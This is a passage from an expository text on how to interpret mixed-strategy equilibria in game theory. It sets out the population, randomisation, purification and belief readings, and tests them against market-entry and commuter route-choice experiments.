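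In other games, a small change in the shares can lead the populations away from the mixed equilibrium. Suppose one population fills player 1's position in the concert game and another fills player 2's. In the mixed equilibrium, two thirds of the first population and one third of the second choose concert B. If the share in the first population rises to 0.7, members of the second earn 0.7 from B and 0.6 from S, so more of them choose B. Members of the first population then also prefer B, and both shares rise until everybody chooses B.

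Commuters can learn the shares because they play the same game every day. In most repeated games, players can punish one another or build a reputation, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that anonymity rules out such complications. Yesterday's traffic therefore matters only as a guide to today's. A driver's belief about the shares becomes approximately right after a long time, but is exactly right only in the limit.

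Drivers might also copy whoever had the shorter trip. Copying moves the share on A towards 0.6 as long as both roads are in use. But as Weibull pointed out, people cannot copy a better action that nobody uses.

Oechssler (1994), in *An Evolutionary Interpretation of Mixed-Strategy Equilibria*, asks when players who learn from the current shares of each action reach a mixed equilibrium. A finite population meets in random pairs to play a symmetric game. In every period, each player has some chance of revising their action. A player who can revise switches to a best reply to the current shares, unless they are already playing one.

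With two actions, the outcome depends on the type of game. If 53 of 100 people choose X in the X/Y game, only X-players want to switch. The numbers may overshoot, but they eventually reach 50 each and stay there. If the game instead rewards players for choosing the same action, the process moves away from the mixed equilibrium.

With three actions, as in rock, paper, scissors, the process can fail to reach a mixed equilibrium even if it is the only symmetric equilibrium. Suppose that eleven of 30 players choose rock, nine choose paper and ten choose scissors. Rock and paper both earn 1/30 on average, and scissors loses 2/30. The scissors players therefore switch, but all eleven rock players already have a best reply and stay, so rock still has more than ten players. No other division leads to ten of each in a single step, so the process never gets there unless it starts there. Oechssler shows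 that in such games the shares cycle around the equilibrium forever.

Players can choose each action as often as the mixed equilibrium requires and still not produce its outcome. Oechssler recalls a version of the concert game in which two players respond to each other's past choices. Each goes to each concert with the equilibrium frequency, but they always go to different concerts, so their choices lack the independence that the equilibrium requires.

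Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, describes equilibrium as the steady state of a community whose members grope short-sightedly towards the best choice. On this view, evolutionary arguments support equilibrium analysis where they make sense. Oechssler's cycles show that, for mixed equilibria, we must check the argument game by game. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) similarly remark that the steady-state interpretation could fit animals or even flowers, but that its users have to specify the forces that rule out other steady states.

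### When there is no population

The population reading also assumes that a population exists. In the road game, the drivers are that population. In a game between two particular people, the reading replaces each person with a population and assumes that members of the two populations are matched at random, as in the mass-action passage of Nash's thesis.

Fixed habits can survive in a large population because a player rarely meets the same opponent twice and cannot look up a stranger's past. Repeated play between the same two players changes the game. If the same two radio operators choose a channel every day and one always chooses X, the other will notice and settle on Y, so the pair ends up in a pure equilibrium with no half-and-half split. In matching pennies, a player with a fixed habit would lose every round once the opponent noticed it. If customers could identify the dishonest repair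 experts in Osborne's example, those experts would no longer earn as much as the honest ones.

A single conflict between two countries involves no population of players. One can say that a country attacks with probability 0.3 because 30 per cent of countries in its position would attack, but nobody has observed these countries, and the opponent does not face one drawn at random from them. The population reading therefore explains large anonymous games well, but it is doubtful for many of the two-player games that textbooks use to introduce mixed strategies.

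### Randomising on purpose

The population reading is weak when a player faces the same opponent repeatedly, and this is where the best argument for deliberate randomisation applies. Such a player may randomise to avoid being predictable, which is the role that von Neumann and Morgenstern gave to mixing. Suppose that player 1 in matching pennies chooses heads with probability h, and that player 2 may learn h. If so, player 2 wins with probability h or 1 − h, whichever is larger. If player 2 doesn't learn h and tosses a fair coin, every h is equally good for player 1. Any positive chance of discovery therefore makes h = ½ player 1's only best choice.

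Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, build this into a model for two-player games in which each player privately estimates the probability that the opponent will find out their mixed strategy. They show that, in general, the model has an equilibrium close to any mixed equilibrium of the original game, except for mixed equilibria of an unusual kind. In the model's equilibrium, almost every player strictly prefers what they do.

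In the concert game, however, the players in this model do not randomise. Player 1 gains from being found out, because player 2 will then go to concert B too. Suppose the players' estimates of the chance of discovery are spread evenly between 0 and 3 per cent. Player 1 chooses B if player 1's estimate is above about 1 per cent, and S otherwise. Player 2 doesn't know the estimate and expects B with a probability of about ⅔, as in the mixed equilibrium. Reny and Robson therefore interpret a mixed strategy as a combination of deliberate randomisation and the opponent's uncertainty about which randomisation the player uses.

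Players in a large anonymous game have no reason to randomise to conceal their choices. Khan and colleagues established the ex post Nash property, which implies that a driver who learned every other driver's choice would gain nothing by changing their own. Oechssler accordingly asks what incentive anyone has to randomise when they meet strangers whose past they cannot observe. If using a randomising device lowers a player's payoff even slightly, players who are indifferent between the actions will not use it.

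The other objection is that people rarely behave this way. Oechssler quotes Rubinstein, who in 1988 called the idea of a player holding a lottery before the game "intuitively ridiculous". Schmeidler remarked that mixed strategies often have no meaning in real situations, which is a reason to look for pure equilibria. Hosoya and Yu (2021), in *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games*, add that mixed strategies are poor advice, because a mediator would find it hard to propose that both sides of a dispute choose their actions by lottery, and the sides would probably refuse. Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that even children who play matching pennies choose at random, since they are usually trying to guess or mislead each other.

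### Small private differences in payoffs

Harsanyi argued in a 1973 article that players are not really indifferent. A payoff table only approximates what people want, and each player also has small private reasons for preferring one action. The player follows these reasons and takes a definite action, which looks random to the others because they cannot see the reasons.

In the two-player social-isolation game, staying at home pays 0.4, going out pays 1 if the other player stays at home, and each player goes out with probability 0.6 in the symmetric equilibrium. Suppose that going out also pays player i an extra amount tᵢ, which only player i knows. Each player's tᵢ is drawn independently and uniformly from the interval between −ε and ε.

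If the other player goes out with probability p, going out is worth 1 − p + tᵢ, so player i goes out if tᵢ is above p − 0.6. The probability of this is (ε + 0.6 − p)/(2ε). In a symmetric equilibrium it must equal p, which gives

p = (0.6 + ε)/(1 + 2ε).

| Private differences up to | Player goes out if tᵢ is above | Probability of going out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | −0.017 | 0.583 |
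| 0.01 | −0.002 | 0.598 |

As the private differences shrink, the probability tends to 0.6. No player randomises, and only a player exactly at the threshold is indifferent. The equilibrium probability no longer looks like something a player must choose for the opponent's sake, because it comes from the players' thresholds, which are best replies to each other.

The limit would be 0.6 for any continuous distribution of tᵢ, although the probability for a given ε depends on the distribution. Harsanyi proved more generally that in almost all finite games, every equilibrium, pure or mixed, is the limit of pure equilibria of games with small private payoff differences, provided that these are independent across players. In some games where players move in sequence, however, there are mixed equilibria that are not limits of this kind.

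In a large population, Harsanyi's idea complements the population reading because it can explain who takes which action. Suppose that driver i in the road game needs 0.01i extra minutes to reach road B, which is less than a second for everybody. The equilibrium share on A becomes 0.6001. The drivers who live furthest from B take A, and nearly all drivers strictly prefer the road they take.

The main objection is that the private differences are unexplained. Oechssler, following Rubinstein, argues that if they affect payoffs, the model should include them explicitly. They must also be independent, since a common influence such as the weather would break the result. Nor do they guarantee that the players reach the equilibrium. *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* studies a large population whose members have slightly different payoffs and learn over time. It finds that learning can sometimes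 justify mixed equilibria in games with three actions, but that an equilibrium's stability often depends on how the differences are distributed.

A variant lets players condition their actions on private signals that do not affect payoffs, such as their mood. Osborne and Rubinstein raise three criticisms of it. People usually give reasons for what they do, so it is odd to suppose that irrelevant factors determine their choices. The resulting behaviour is also fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on breakfast, a rise in the price of eggs can change how often the manager takes each action and disrupt the other players' beliefs. Finally, anyone who applies the idea, for example to price competition, ought to identify the signals and show that they are rich enough to produce the equilibrium, which economists rarely do.

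Replacing every mixed equilibrium exactly with a pure one requires especially rich signals when there are uncountably many actions, such as all the prices between 0 and 1. The signals must then form a saturated space, and Hosoya and Yu think it unlikely that people receive such finely varied information. They prove that approximate replacement requires much less. Roughly, it is enough that no single value of a player's signal has positive probability once the other players' signals are known. For any ε > 0, there is then a pure strategy whose payoffs differ from those of the mixed one by less than ε, whatever the others do. This strategy uses only finitely many actions, which suits real people, who do not adjust their behaviour to every small change in what they observe.

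### Mixed strategies as beliefs

A mixed strategy can also describe what other people expect a player to do. In the concert game, player 1 chooses a definite concert, and the probability of ⅔ measures player 2's uncertainty about that choice. The indifference puzzle does not arise, because nobody has to randomize with those probabilities. However, we then need to explain why the beliefs should form an equilibrium.

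Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, show that two players' beliefs about each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both payoff functions, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes about their action. Here a player is rational if they maximise expected payoff given their beliefs, and knows something if they assign it probability 1.

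In the proof, the players are Rowena and Colin. Colin knows that Rowena is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her belief about him. His belief about her therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to her belief about him. By the same argument, her belief gives positive probability only to best replies to his. These are exactly the conditions for a mixed equilibrium.

With three or more players, this is not enough, partly because two players may disagree about what a third will do. Aumann and Brandenburger then need a common prior, meaning that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. The beliefs must also be common knowledge: everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on. Examples in the paper show that the result can fail if any one condition is dropped. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since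 players can reach an equilibrium by accident.

The best argument for the belief reading is that it fits a game between particular people who meet once. It needs no population, no deliberate randomizing and no private payoff differences. Its weakness is that it predicts little. As Osborne and Rubinstein note, a player may take any best reply to the equilibrium beliefs, including actions the equilibrium strategy never uses.

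In the road game, if all drivers believe that 60 per cent will take A, they are all indifferent, so they could all take A without acting against their beliefs. The journey would then take 30 minutes instead of 22. With two players, a single choice can hardly refute the belief that a player will choose A with probability 60 per cent, but with a continuum the share on A is visible the same morning. In a large game, the beliefs can be correct only if the actual shares match them, which again raises the question of what produces the shares.

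Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues more generally that game theorists usually define a strategy as a plan of action but do not use the concept consistently with that definition. In his view, an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan together with the considerations that make it optimal. This view fits the concert game well, because player 1's probability of ⅔ depends only on player 2's payoffs. That is strange for a plan of player 1's, but natural for a consideration that keeps both of player 2's actions reasonable.

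Rubinstein also regards game theory as a study of the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not as an attempt to predict behaviour. On this view, data on individual choices are not evidence against a mixed equilibrium. For those who want predictions, the readings differ in ways experiments can detect.

### Variation within people and between people

Suppose we observe 100 drivers on 100 mornings, and about 60 per cent of all trips use road A. We can determine which reading is right from the records of individual drivers, but not from this total.

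| Reading | One driver over many mornings | Differences between drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares | Always the same road | Some always on A, others always on B |
| Deliberate randomisation | A on about 60 mornings in 100 | Only small, by chance |
| Private payoff differences that change daily | A on about 60 mornings in 100 | Only small, by chance |
| Private payoff differences that last | Always the same road | Some always on A, others always on B |
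| Beliefs | No prediction | No prediction |

If every driver randomises, the number of mornings a driver takes A has a standard deviation of about 5 around a mean of 60, so a driver who took A on 80 mornings would be very unusual. With fixed habits, each driver takes A on either none or all of the 100 mornings. In a finite population, daily totals also help distinguish the two cases. Exactly 60 drivers take A each morning if habits are fixed, but the number varies with a standard deviation of about 5 if drivers randomise.

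Deliberate randomisation and private reasons that change daily look the same in these records. To tell them apart, one would have to observe the reasons, for example by recording which drivers had a delivery to make.

### Market-entry experiments

Experimenters have studied this question in market-entry games. Each player decides whether to enter a market or stay out, and the payoff from entering falls as more players enter. Entering the market corresponds to taking Road A in the road game, except that in the experiments the payoff from staying out is usually fixed.

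Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, had groups of 20 subjects decide repeatedly whether to enter a market of known capacity. The subjects differed considerably in how they decided, but the groups quickly coordinated. Rapoport, Seale and colleagues (1998), in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, varied the capacity at random and tested both gains and losses. The number of entrants was again close to equilibrium, and the large differences between individuals did not diminish with practice.

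These findings count against a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which the subjects would differ only by chance, but they do not establish a pure equilibrium either. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, report that in the earlier experiments some subjects seemed to randomise and others always did the same thing. They suspected that the sessions had been too short, or the capacity had changed too often, for the subjects to settle down.

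Their own experiment kept the game fixed for 100 rounds. University of Pittsburgh students played in groups of six, and each chose between staying out, which paid $8, and entering, which paid 8 + 2(2.1 − m) dollars if m players entered. Four randomly chosen rounds counted for payment. In a pure equilibrium, two players always enter and earn $8.20 each, and four always stay out. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, every player enters with probability 0.22, so on average 1.32 players enter.

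Duffy and Hopkins prove that two standard models of learning lead to a pure equilibrium in the long run. In one, players repeat actions that have paid well. In the other, they also take into account what their other action would have paid. To see why the symmetric equilibrium is unstable, suppose one player starts entering with probability 0.32 instead of 0.22. The other five now expect 1.2 other entrants and lose 20 cents on average by entering, so they enter less often. This makes entering profitable for the first player, who enters even more often. Small differences therefore grow until some players always enter and the others never do, which Duffy and Hopkins call sorting.

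There were nine sessions, three at each of three levels of information. With limited information, subjects learned only their own payoffs and did not know that they were playing against others. With aggregate information, they knew the payoff rule and learned how many had entered. With full information, they also learned who had entered. The table shows how often each subject entered during the last 50 rounds of the first session at each level, ordered from the least to the most frequent entrant.

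| | Six subjects' entry frequencies | Average number of entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Limited information | 0, 0.08, 0.20, 0.32, 0.36, 0.58 | 1.54 |
| Aggregate information | 0, 0, 0.44, 0.46, 0.54, 0.60 | 2.04 |
| Full information | 0, 0, 0, 0.02, 0.98, 1 | 2.00 |
| Pure equilibrium | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 0.22 for each | 1.32 |

The average numbers in the second and third rows are almost the same, but the individual records are very different. A subject who entered with probability 0.22 would have an entry frequency between about 0.10 and 0.34 in 95 per cent of cases. Only two of the six subjects in the first row, and none in the other two rows, are in that range. The second row is closer to an asymmetric equilibrium in which two players stay out and the other four randomise, though these four entered more often than the 0.37 it requires.

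With full information, one group reached a pure equilibrium for good in round 54 and another in round 85. The third held one only from round 63 to 69, but in its last ten rounds four of the six subjects always chose the same action. The groups with less information moved towards sorting only near the end, if at all. Neither learning model predicts this difference, because neither uses information about who entered.

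The experiment supports the population reading of a mixture for small groups that play the same game many times and can see one another's choices, but it is weaker evidence about large anonymous populations. Sorting occurs because players do not count themselves among the other entrants, and this effect shrinks as the group grows. In a continuum, all players face the same share, so nothing pushes identical drivers towards fixed habits. Commuters also usually lack the information that helped most, since they see how full a road is but not who is on it.

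A route-choice experiment is closer to their situation. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters Route Choice Behaviour*, had groups of 18 subjects choose between a main road and a side road for 200 rounds. In equilibrium, twelve take the main road and six take the side road. The average numbers were very close to this, but the number on each road fluctuated until the end. The fluctuations were somewhat smaller when subjects learned the travel times on both roads instead of only their own.

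These subjects did not settle into a pure equilibrium, in which the number of subjects on each road would be constant. They did not play a symmetric mixed equilibrium either. Subjects who changed roads more often earned less, whereas in that equilibrium how often a subject changed would not affect expected earnings. Some subjects tended to change after a slow trip, and others after a fast one.

Fixed habits and variable choices can even occur in the same person. *An experimental study of coordination and learning* let subjects enter one of two markets or stay out. With experience, most subjects adopted a fixed rule of entering when the markets' combined capacity exceeded a personal cutoff. They still chose between the two markets randomly, with probabilities that depended on the difference between the two capacities.
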